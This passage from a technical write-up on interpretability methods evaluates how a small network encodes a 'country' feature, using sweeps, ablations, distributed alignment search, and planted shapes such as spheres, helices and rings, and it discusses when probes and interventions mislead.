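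The radial moves test whether changing the distance is enough to change the answer (sufficiency). Mean ablation tests whether the network can still predict country without the plane (necessity). The last column is evidence that the edits are specific, because an edit that disrupted the whole layer would change the other outputs too.

#### The sweep

The sweep gives the most direct evidence of shape because the boundary comes from the network rather than from a probe. The boundary closes into an ellipse, so the network responds to both coordinates. If the network used only a band along one axis, the boundary would be two parallel lines.

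The sweep also covers positions where no real sentence falls. If the ellipse closes only there, the second coordinate doesn't affect predictions on real sentences. Plotting the real sentences on the map would show whether this is the case.

Each map also depends on the values in the other 62 dimensions, which can shift the lines of the h3 detectors. The analyst should therefore draw the map for many sentences and check that the boundary stays in roughly the same place.

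#### Why inward moves fail more often

Outward moves almost always worked, while nearly a fifth of inward moves failed, possibly because the country region is bounded. A sentence can leave the region by moving far enough in any direction, but to enter it, the sentence must stop within the boundary. If the analyst moves every sentence to the same distance from the centre, some may land outside the ellipse where it is narrow.

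A mismatch between the probe's plane and the network's plane could have the same effect. Suppose the network reads the position x along one direction, and the analyst edits along another direction at an angle φ to it. If a sentence varies only along the network's direction, multiplying its edited coordinate by s changes x to

x(1 − (1 − s) cos²φ)

Setting the edited coordinate to zero still leaves x sin²φ. Outward moves have no such limit, because s can be as large as we like.

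With an overlap of 0.757, the two planes could be about 67° apart in one direction. At that angle, 85 per cent of the distance remains after an inward move, so a sentence at 3 can get no closer than about 2.5 and would stay outside a boundary at 2. Repeating the inward moves in the gradient plane would test this explanation.

#### What an accuracy of 0.501 means

Mean ablation of a radial code replaces every sentence's position with the average, which lies near the centre, where the network predicts "country". In the four-point example, the average is x = 0, so every sentence gets the same answer. About half the sentences mention a country, so a network that always answered "country" would have an accuracy of about 0.5, which is consistent with the measured 0.501.

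The accuracy alone doesn't establish the entrant's conclusion that no usable copy of country remains outside the plane, though the conclusion may be right. Suppose the ablation shrinks every position in the four-point example to 43 per cent of its original value, as it would if the edited direction were about 41° from the right one. The points at ±3 move to ±1.29 and those at ±1 to ±0.43. With a boundary at 2, the network classifies all four as "country" and scores 50 per cent, although the distances still separate the classes perfectly.

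Training a new nonlinear probe on the ablated activations would detect such a remnant. Measuring the AUC of the network's country logit would also help, since a weak second copy could still affect how the sentences rank without changing any answer.

The analyst can also replace each sentence's position in the plane with that of another sentence, the donor, chosen at random. If the plane determines the answer, the prediction should match the donor's country label and agree with the sentence's own label only about half the time. Each new position is one that a real sentence occupies, unlike the overall average.

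### Distributed alignment search

Exchanging part of an activation vector between two inputs is the basis of distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). The analyst starts with a hypothesis about which variables the network computes, and the method searches for directions that behave like them. For country at layer L, it works as follows:

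1. Choose a number of dimensions k, and start with any rotation R of the 64-dimensional space. The hypothesis is that the first k coordinates of Rh hold country.
2. Pick a target sentence and a source sentence. Replace the target's first k rotated coordinates with the source's, then rotate back.
3. Run the later layers on the result. If the hypothesis is right, the country output should follow the source and the other seven outputs should follow the target.
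4. Measure how much probability the network gives to those predicted outputs, and adjust R by gradient descent to increase it. The network's own weights stay fixed.
5. After many such steps, test the final rotation on new pairs of sentences.

The swap in the second step is

ĥ = R⁻¹((I − D)R h_target + D R h_source)

where D is a diagonal matrix with ones in the first k places and zeros elsewhere. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, use the same formula but allow R to be any invertible matrix.

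The score on new pairs is the interchange intervention accuracy. According to *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a perfect score for every variable means that all possible interventions have the same effect in the hypothesis and the network. The score needs a baseline, because if source and target have the same country label in half the pairs, a swap that does nothing gets about half the country answers right. It is better to report the score separately for pairs with different labels.

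Standard DAS needs a fixed k, so trying several values means repeating the whole search for each one. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which avoids this by learning which coordinates to swap, using a mask with values between 0 and 1.

A high score does not mean that the network stores the variable as a single unit. In their first experiments, Geiger and colleagues found perfect alignments for two relations, equality and lexical entailment (whether one word implies another). They could break the entailment representation into parts that encoded the identities of the words, but not the equality representation.

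#### The one-dimensional result

The entrant who described country as an XOR with food used DAS to find a single direction at layer L. According to the public summary, swapping the coordinate along that direction flips the network's output. The summary doesn't include a success rate.

A one-dimensional swap can work even when a linear probe fails. In the four-point example, x completely determines country, so replacing the target's x with the source's always gives the source's answer. The later layers decode x, so DAS doesn't need a single threshold that separates the classes. For the same reason, a successful swap doesn't distinguish a band from an ordinary linear feature.

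The result also doesn't rule out a two-dimensional code. Take the earlier arrangement with four inner clusters at distance 1 and four outer clusters at distance 3, and suppose the network answers "country" within distance 2. If we swap only the coordinate along the food axis, pairs with different labels give these results:

| Target | Source | Position after the swap | Distance | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
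| Outer | Inner | (±0.87, ±1.50) | 1.73 | Country |
| Inner | Outer | (±2.60, ±0.50) | 2.65 | No country |

Both answers match the source, so the one-dimensional swap scores 100 per cent even though this network uses both coordinates. Swapping only the second coordinate would fail on every pair with different labels. A sweep or a separate ablation of each direction would give more information about the second dimension than the DAS result does.

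Swapping x also transfers the source's food sign. If a sentence at −1 is the source and a sentence at +3 is the target, the target moves to −1 and now has the position of a sentence without food. The food output will change unless the network can get food from elsewhere in the layer. To change country alone, we can combine the source's distance with the target's sign:

x′ = sign(x_target) × |x_source|

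In a plane, the equivalent edit combines the source's distance from the centre with the target's angle. No rotation can separate distance from angle, so the edit needs a nonlinear map.

### How flexible the map can be

Nonlinear maps make the hypothesis harder to refute. Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful nonlinear map can align any such hypothesis with a neural network (cited by Grant and colleagues).

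On a finite dataset where every sentence has its own activation vector, a flexible enough map can appear to confirm that layer L has a coordinate for "exactly one of country and question", even if the later layers don't use that combined label. The map can act as a lookup table that stores the label in one coordinate and everything else in the others. After a swap, the inverse map can return the activation vector of a real sentence whose normal outputs match the hypothesis's predictions, so the network gives the predicted answers.

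The radial swap has much less freedom. Choosing a plane in 64 dimensions takes 124 numbers, choosing its centre takes two more, and the conversion from coordinates to distance and angle has no learned parameters. If the analyst chooses the plane with a bottleneck probe or gradients before making any swaps, the swap score also can't influence the choice.

Testing on new sentences helps to detect a map that has only memorised its training sentences, but a flexible map could still learn a variable that the network doesn't use and score well on new sentences. As a control, the analyst can run the same search for a variable that the network shouldn't use, such as the country–question combination. If that search scores equally well, a high score for country is little evidence that the network uses country.

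### Swaps that work through a dormant pathway

Even a search limited to linear maps can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a swap can change the output as if it had changed a feature, but by activating a pathway that is normally dormant.

We can reproduce the effect with two units. The first holds a feature as −1 or +1, but later layers ignore it. The second is zero for every real input, but later layers would respond strongly if it changed. Now swap along the diagonal direction (1, 1)/√2 from a source at (1, 0) to a target at (−1, 0):

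(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

The swap changes the second unit from 0 to 1, which changes the output. Source and target differ only in the first unit, so the swap depends on the feature, but it affects the output only through the second unit. An analyst could easily conclude that the network reads the feature along the diagonal, although on real inputs the network never uses the first unit and the second unit never changes.

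A search such as DAS can find these directions because it rewards any rotation that changes the output as predicted. Layer L's 53 silent units provide many such directions. The bottleneck plane also includes those units, through the probe's barely trained weights on them. Even the gradient plane can include them, since a gradient measures how the output would respond if a unit changed, whether or not it ever does.

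Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that intuitive and desirable explanations can also meet the technical definition of an illusion. They attribute the illusions seen in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their alignments. The disagreement is limited. Makelov and colleagues do not reject subspace patching, and they explore what extra evidence would show that a subspace is faithful to the model. Wu and colleagues accept that Makelov and colleagues' examples have advanced the field.

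The objection seems right that we can split almost any direction into a part that affects the next layer and a part that doesn't, so finding such a split is not enough to dismiss a result. To judge the result in the puzzle, we have to know whether the part that affects the output also varies across real sentences.

We can test whether the silent units are responsible for the flip rates by setting the plane's weights on those 53 units to zero, making the two axes perpendicular again and repeating the edits. If the flip rates hardly change, the silent units were not responsible. Some combinations of the 11 active units may also vary very little, so we should check the variance along each edited direction.

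### Edits that no sentence could produce

Dormant pathways are one case of a broader problem. An edit can create an activation vector unlike any the network normally produces. Grant and colleagues tested three common methods: adding the difference between class means, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. With each method, the edited activations differed from the natural ones more than the natural ones differed from each other.

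Even swapping one coordinate between two country sentences could move the target out of the country region, although both sentences have the same label. For example, if two points lie at (r, 0) and (0, r) on the edge of a disc, combining the first coordinate of the first point with the second coordinate of the second gives (r, r), which is 1.41r from the centre and so outside the disc. Grant and colleagues prove that some swap will move a point out of the natural region unless that region is a box aligned with the swapped axes.

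#### A flip caused by a silent unit

Grant and colleagues give a small worked example of a misleading edit. A layer of four numbers feeds three ReLU units, and the network answers "class A" if the sum of their outputs is positive. The difference between the class means is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the class B vector (0, 0, 1, 0) gives

(0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5)

The sum rises from 0 to 0.5, so the answer changes to class A. But the whole increase comes from the third ReLU unit, which outputs zero for every natural vector of either class. The change therefore gives little evidence about how the network normally recognises class A.

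The edited vector also contains a negative number, −0.5. If the four inputs had come from a ReLU layer, as the activations at layer L do, no sentence could produce that vector. Replacing −0.5 with zero brings the sum back to 0, and the flip disappears.

At layer L, a moved sentence will usually have this problem if the plane includes the silent units. A silent unit starts at zero, so any change makes it either positive, which is unusual, or negative, which a ReLU cannot output. If the plane's weights on these units have random signs, a single move will make about half of them negative.

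Cutting the negative values off at zero moves the sentence to a different position in the plane. A more careful edit finds the vector closest to h that has the required position and no negative entries:

minimise |h′ − h|² subject to Qᵀh′ = z′ and h′ ≥ 0

The analyst should also require the silent units to stay at zero. This allows small changes in the other 62 dimensions, so the analyst has less control over them. If no vector satisfies the conditions, the analyst should leave that position blank on the sweep map.

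#### When an unusual vector matters

Unusual activation vectors don't always invalidate a result. If an edited vector differs from natural ones only in directions that the later layers ignore, the difference doesn't change the predictions. Grant and colleagues stress that the harm depends on the claim. In the cluster example, the swapped position (0.87, 1.50) belongs to no natural cluster. This hardly matters if the analyst only wants to know whether the food axis affects country, but it matters more if they use the result to argue for a band.

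Some side effects appear only in certain contexts. Grant and colleagues extend their small network so that the edited vector gives class A when another input, the context, is below 0.75 and class C when it is above. Without the edit, the network gives class C only when the context is at least 1. An analyst who tested only low values would miss this difference. In the puzzle, the other 62 dimensions provide the context, so the tests should include sentences with many combinations of the other seven features. Changes in the other logits are also more informative than changes in yes/no predictions, because a logit can shift a lot without crossing the threshold.

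#### Keeping edits close to real activations

One remedy is to move an edited vector to the nearest point in the convex hull of the natural activations for the intended class, which is the set of all weighted averages of those activations. In the worked example, this removes the activity in the third ReLU unit, and the edited vector no longer crosses the boundary.

However, the corrected edit gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), halfway between the two natural class A vectors. The network doesn't assign this average to class A either, so the failure of the corrected edit is weak evidence about the original one. The problem is worse for a radial code, because the convex hull of a ring includes the disc inside it. A "no country" edit could therefore lie among the country sentences and still pass the check. The distance to the nearest real activation of the intended class is a better test for this shape.

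Grant and colleagues also train alignments with an extra loss that pulls each swapped vector towards the average of natural vectors with the expected variable values. In a simulated task with ten classes, the distance between the edited and natural distributions was 0.032 with the usual DAS loss and 0.007 with the new one, while swap accuracy was 0.997 and 0.999 respectively. The alignments trained with the new loss also transferred better to classes outside the training set. The researchers caution that edits closer to natural activations may still involve a hidden pathway.

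This loss can set the wrong target for a magnitude code. If country is the only variable in the hypothesis, the target for "no country" is the average of the points at −3 and +3. That average is 0, where the network answers "country", so the loss would pull the edit towards the wrong answer. Averaging separately for sentences with and without food avoids this. In the plane, the analyst would average within each combination of food and sentiment.

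### An order for the tests

For the radial reading of country, the analyst could proceed as follows:

1. **Fix the plane in advance.** Use training sentences to choose the plane, its centre and the typical distance of each class in each direction. Leave out the silent units. Make all later measurements on new sentences.
2. **Sweep the plane.** Draw the map for many settings of the other dimensions, and mark where real sentences lie. Two parallel boundary lines across the occupied area would favour a band. If the boundary moves a lot from sentence to sentence, the plane alone does not determine the answer.
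3. **Move sentences inward and outward.** Use the other class's typical distance in the same direction instead of moving everything to the centre. If most answers stay the same, distance in this plane is not sufficient to change them.
4. **Rotate sentences around the centre.** Keep the distance fixed and move each sentence to a direction that other sentences occupy. If country changes as often as it does under radial moves, the code is not mainly radial. An elliptical boundary can cause some changes, so compare them with the sweep map.
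5. **Repeat the edits in random planes.** Choose these planes within the 11 active units, and move the activation vectors by the same distances. Such planes overlap the chosen one by about 0.43 on average, so some flips are likely. If they flip country as often as the chosen plane does, the original result has no bearing on that plane in particular.
6. **Remove the information in the plane.** Give each sentence a random donor's position, then separately set all positions to the average and train a new nonlinear probe. If predictions still follow the sentences' own labels after the donor swap, the network has another copy. If only the new probe succeeds, information remains that the network does not use in its usual way.
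7. **Ablate one direction at a time.** If removing the direction close to food destroys country and removing the other has almost no effect, a band describes the network's behaviour nearly as well as a disc.
8. **Measure the other outputs.** Report changes in their logits as well as their predictions. Large changes would mean that the edit is not specific to country, although some change in food and sentiment is expected when sentences rotate.
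9. **Check the edited vectors.** Count negative entries and units in h3 that switch on after an edit but never for real sentences. Measure the distance to the nearest real activation too. If the flips disappear when the analyst keeps only edits that pass these checks, the case for the shape fails, even if the original flip rate was high.

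## Checking the methods on models with a known geometry

BlueDot has not published the solution, so we can't check the entrants' readings of the country feature's shape against it. The puzzle's third task, training a new model with a more interesting code, partly makes up for this. Several entrants chose a shape and then trained a network to use it, so we can compare each method's result with the intended shape.

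### A near-perfect shape with almost no effect

One entrant reserved three of layer L's 64 units for country and built two models. In the first, country sentences belong on an inner sphere and the others on an outer sphere, with both classes spread over every direction. In the second, the sentences surround a helical curve, and country depends on the distance from the curve. Training first pushed the three units into the shape, then pushed the rest of the network to respond to it.

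The entrant tested both models after each stage of training. A fixed readout scored each sentence by whether its distance was closer to the planned country radius or to the other one. A replacement test put country positions and then non-country positions into the three units, left the other 61 alone, and measured the difference in the country logit. Each cell gives the sphere's result first and the helix's second:

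| Stage | Fixed readout (AUC) | Linear probe, all 64 units (AUC) | Other 61 units only (AUC) | Effect of replacement (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positions confined to the shape | 0.202 / 0.118 | 0.9996 / 0.9997 | 0.9996 / 0.9997 | 0.019 / 0.036 |
| Positions spread over the shape | 0.559 / 0.310 | 0.9993 / 0.9994 | 0.9981 / 0.9994 | 0.021 / 0.037 |
| Classes at separate radii | 0.9998 / 0.9996 | 0.9998 / 0.9997 | 0.9998 / 0.9996 | 0.0188 / 0.0389 |
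| Network trained to respond | 0.9997 / 0.9940 | 0.574 / 0.671 | 0.576 / 0.607 | 3.08 / 1.90 |
| Final models | 0.9997 / 0.9927 | 0.620 / 0.599 | 0.573 / 0.568 | 3.50 / 2.69 |

Once the classes had separate radii, the shape predicted country almost perfectly. But replacing the shape changed the network's odds of "country" by only about 2 per cent for the sphere and 4 per cent for the helix. The other 61 units predicted country just as well, and the later layers evidently used those. After further training, the same replacement multiplied the odds by about 22 for the sphere and 7 for the helix, although the readout had hardly changed.

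An analyst who began by comparing probes would not have been misled at that stage. The linear probe's AUC was above 0.999, so the analyst would have treated country as an ordinary linear feature, which fairly describes what the network was using. The risk is in starting with a plot of the three units, which would show two clean shells. In the final models, the fixed readout beats the linear probe by 0.38 for the sphere and 0.39 for the helix, so comparing probes does flag country.

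The earlier stages could mislead in two smaller ways. First, the initial readouts of 0.202 and 0.118 could be mistaken for failures. Reversing them gives 0.798 and 0.882, so distance already carried a good deal of information about country, but in the opposite order to the one planned. Second, a trained probe would have found this information and might have suggested a radial code that the network barely used.

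A plot can also mislead by looking right when the readout is poor. At the next stage, the entrant's measure of how evenly the positions cover the shape was above 0.99 out of 1 for both models, but the readout for the sphere performed close to chance. The points formed the planned shape with the two classes mixed together. The measure is also fairly weak for the sphere, because it counts points in eight sectors around the vertical axis and ignores height, so a single ring around the equator would get the maximum score.

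### Testing the finished sphere and helix

The replacement result is not fully independent evidence, because the later training rewarded the network for responding to exactly this kind of edit. The entrant therefore ran further tests on sentences held out from training:

- **Removal.** Setting the three units' code to zero reduced the AUC of the network's country output to 0.532 for the sphere and 0.565 for the helix.
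- **Swap.** Exchanging the codes of a country sentence and a non-country sentence shifted the country logit in the expected direction, by 4.44 and 7.19.
- **Path.** Moving the code gradually from the country radius to the other radius lowered the country logit at every step, by 3.50 and 5.17 in total.
- **Specificity.** In the swap test, the country logit moved 92 and 128 times as far as the other seven logits did on average.

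The swap is the most convincing of these because it uses codes the network produced for real sentences. The removal test uses AUC, which avoids the ambiguity of the 0.501 accuracy in the original puzzle.

The path and replacement tests give different results for the helix. Both measure the change in logit between the two radii, but the path stays at one position along the helix, while the replacement test averages over the whole curve. For the sphere, the two tests agree almost exactly (both 3.50). For the helix, the change is 5.17 on the path and 2.69 on average, so the network probably responds much more strongly at some positions than at others. Coverage of positions was also less even on the helix (0.78) than on the sphere (nearly 1). Testing only that path would have overestimated how well the network uses the shape as a whole.

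The remaining 61 units still contain a little information about country. For the sphere, the entrant's table shows that the amount fell slightly in the last stage, from 0.576 to 0.573. The entrant writes that it rose, but the figure that rose was the linear AUC for the full layer. The training discouraged only linear copies, so a nonlinear copy could survive in the 61 units. The removal test suggests that the network makes little use of any such copy. A nonlinear probe on those units would test whether one exists.

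The sphere also provides a check on bottleneck probes, which we can work out without running the model. Take an inner sphere of radius r and an outer sphere of radius R, with points spread evenly over each. If we project them onto a line, a share r/R of the outer points lands among the inner ones. If we project them onto a plane, the share is

1 − √(1 − (r/R)²)

At r/R = 1/3, these shares are 33.3 and 5.7 per cent. With equally common classes, the best accuracy is 83.3 per cent with one dimension, 97.1 per cent with two and 100 per cent with three. Someone who stopped at two because the accuracy was already high would wrongly report a disc inside a ring. In the original puzzle, a probe with all 64 units did no better than one with two learned directions, which is evidence against a missing third dimension for country.

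### An address that selects the unit

In the model where question, number and colour together select one of eight units, the selected unit holds the answer for country, a partner unit holds the opposite answer, and the other six stay neutral. Two country sentences can therefore store the same answer in different units.

The model classified country with 98.9 per cent accuracy, and the selected unit held the right answer for 99.0 per cent of test sentences. A linear probe reached only 0.636, but a quadratic probe reached about 0.99. The quadratic probe's score may seem surprising because the code depends on three other features.

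The partner units explain how this could happen. Suppose the eight units form four pairs, and the addresses of the two units in a pair differ only in whether the sentence is a question. In each pair, subtract the unit for non-questions from the unit for questions, then add up the four differences to get D. Only one pair is active for any sentence, so if Q and C are +1 for yes and −1 for no, and a unit stores C as +1 or −1 relative to neutral, then

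D = 2QC, and so QD = 2C

A single product of two linear readouts recovers country, so a quadratic probe can find it. With this pairing, D also gives a linear readout of whether question and country agree. The code would then be an XOR with question, spread over four pairs of units, and splitting the sentences by question alone would make country linearly readable within each group. The entrant's pairing may differ, but trying this split for each of the three address features would take only a few extra probes.

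Interventions show that the network uses these units. Rewriting the selected pair flipped 94.5 per cent of country predictions, and setting all eight units to neutral reduced country accuracy to 0.503. The second intervention hardly changed six of the other seven features. The exception was body part, which the network had partly stored in the same units.

In the control, rewriting a random pair that the address had not selected still flipped 28.7 per cent of predictions. If the later layers read only the selected pair, this rate would be close to zero. If they computed D and multiplied it by Q, an opposite answer in an unselected pair would cancel the one in the selected pair and leave the prediction undecided. The measured rate suggests something in between. So the entrant planted a code with one selected pair, but the network decodes it less selectively. Planting a geometry fixes where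 the information goes, but we still have to find out how the later layers turn it into a prediction.

### A ring between two layers

The ring model encodes positive sentiment in the difference between two layers, v = h3 − h2. In two reserved dimensions of v, positive sentences lie on a circle of radius about 0.87, and the others lie near its centre, at an average radius of about 0.02. The radius separates the classes cleanly, but a linear probe on the two dimensions had an accuracy of 0.32, which the entrant describes as chance.

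The shape of the code can explain why an accuracy of 0.32 is well below chance. The non-positive sentences occupy almost a single point, so a straight boundary puts them all on the same side. If the boundary passes near the centre, it also cuts the circle roughly in half. With balanced classes, the probe then scores about 75 per cent if the central group falls on the correct side and about 25 per cent if it falls on the wrong one. A tiny asymmetry in the training data can decide which happens. AUC is the better score to report for this shape because it would be close to 0.5 in either case, since the circle extends equally far on both sides of the centre.

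The entrant's claim that linear tools can't detect this code at any step holds only for the two reserved dimensions. The full 64-dimensional difference still encodes sentiment linearly, and so do all the hidden layers from h0 to h3. An analyst who ran a linear probe on any of these in full would find sentiment and have no reason to look for a ring, while one who already knew which two dimensions to examine would find a clean nonlinear code.

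The entrant also tried to put the ring directly into two dimensions of layer L. The ring formed, and its radius predicted sentiment with a score of 0.98. But a linear probe on the full layer scored 0.93, so the layer still encoded sentiment linearly, as it had with the early sphere.

Ordinary linear and quadratic probes can read differences between layers if they are given h2 and h3 side by side. Any linear readout of v is also a linear readout of the combined layers, since w·(h3 − h2) = w·h3 − w·h2, and the same holds for quadratic readouts. A quadratic probe on the combined 128 numbers could therefore express the ring's radius, although it would have 8,385 coefficients to fit.

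### Two lobes that nobody planned

The entrant who produced the AUC table instead gave country two dimensions of its own, discouraged linear readability there, and let training determine the shape. Country sentences formed two separate clumps with a band of other sentences between them. A linear probe had an AUC of 0.519, and a small network had an AUC of 0.974.

This is the original band with the classes swapped, so country is on the outside. A quadratic probe should therefore have a positive eigenvalue along the line joining the two clumps, whereas the one for country in the puzzle was negative. But the probe could not distinguish the two clumps from a pair of long parallel strips, because its boundary would be much the same for both. The entrant doesn't report the eigenvalues or what determines which clump a country sentence joins. If another feature determines it, dividing the sentences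 by that feature would make country linear within each group.

A second version was meant to have two round clumps but had a single cloud instead. Its linear AUC was 0.650, and the small network again reached 0.974. The probe scores alone would not have shown that the planned shape was missing, so a planted geometry needs checking before anyone uses it as a known answer.

Neither version includes an intervention on the two dimensions. The linear scores may also apply only to those dimensions, since that is where the entrant tried to block linear probes. The rest of the layer could hold a linearly readable copy of the feature, as it did in the ring model.

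### The same split in larger models

Some networks that were not trained for a puzzle show similar gaps between the information they contain and the information they use. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a vision transformer to count shapes. This type of model divides an image into patches, keeps an activation vector for each patch, and collects the result in a separate summary vector. Huang and Chang copied individual vectors between images with different counts to see whether the model's answer changed.

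In the last layers, linear probes read the count from the object patches with more than 90 per cent accuracy, but copying those patches didn't change the answer. Probes on the summary vector passed 90 per cent accuracy in the middle layers, yet copying it had an effect only near the end. In the middle layers, copying an object patch could change the answer from 1 to 2, even though probes read the count from those patches poorly.

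That last case is less clear than the others because Huang and Chang used only linear probes. They suggest that the middle layers may hold a rough signal that attention combines across patches, but those layers may instead encode the count nonlinearly. A nonlinear probe on the same patches would help distinguish these explanations.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) makes a related comparison for true/false judgements. It ranks sparse autoencoder features by how closely they match a probe's weights, and separately by how strongly the model's answer responds to them. Interventions on the two groups suggest that many of the features a probe relies on have little effect on the answer. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), excludes probing alone from its definition of mechanistic interpretability.

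*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest large-scale counterpart to the planted shapes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is four months after June?", with offsets of up to 95 months. The model already represented the starting month and the offset partly as circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. They trained a small set of added weights to bring these circles closer to their ideal form, without training on the answers. Accuracy rose from 36.3 to 73.3 per cent, slightly above the 71.9 per cent from ordinary fine-tuning.

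Cleaner circles do not seem to have caused most of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied only the trained model's positions in the supervised planes into the original model, accuracy rose from 36.3 to 37.3 per cent, about 11 more correct answers out of 1,074. Copying a random subspace of the same size also had almost no effect. Copying the 16 directions in which the two models' activations differed most recovered most of the gain.

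So the training worked largely through directions that its target did not specify. This differs from the early sphere, where the later layers had another copy of the country information and hardly responded to the shape. Llama may well use its circles, and the test shows only that sharpening them is not enough to correct its answers. An analyst who trains a shape into a model and sees its behaviour change still has to edit the shape on its own before concluding that the shape caused the change.

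### Which tests caught which geometry

The table compares the planted models, plus the two lobes that emerged in training:

| Code | Comparing probes | Editing the code | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sphere and helix, before the network responded to them | No gap, because a linear copy remained | Almost no effect | Treating a near-perfect shape as the network's own code |
| Sphere and helix, final | Gaps of 0.38 and 0.39, using the fixed readout | Country followed the edit | Judging the whole helix from one path |
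| Address | Linear 0.636, quadratic about 0.99 | 94.5% of predictions flipped | Leaving out the random pair, which flipped 28.7% |
| Ring between layers | Nonlinear in two dimensions, linear in the full difference | Not reported | Applying the result for two dimensions to the whole network |
| Two lobes | Linear 0.519, small network 0.974 | Not reported | Assuming that the rest of the layer holds no linear copy |

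No single test was right about every model. Comparing probes gave the correct warning in the final models, but it can't show whether a network uses a particular shape. Editing the code showed this for the sphere and the helix. For the address code, only a control edit exposed the difference between the planned decoding and the actual one.

These are small classifiers built on the same frozen sentence encoder, and most are the work of one person, who also chose the tests and reported the results. The entrants mostly give one figure per model, so we don't know how much the results vary between training runs. The competition had no common test for the third task, so the entrants also used different measures. We can't compare a flip rate for one model with a logit shift for another to determine which code the network uses more faithfully.

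The selection of shapes is also narrow. The helix has a single turn because the later layers did not reliably decode one with three, and the two round clumps never formed. Codes that were hard to train are therefore missing, and they might also be the hardest to find. More importantly, each entrant knew where the code was before testing for it and could examine the right three units or two dimensions from the start, which an analyst with an unfamiliar network can't do. In a fairer trial, one person would plant the codes, including some that the network doesn't use, and someone else would look for them without being told which features or units to examine.
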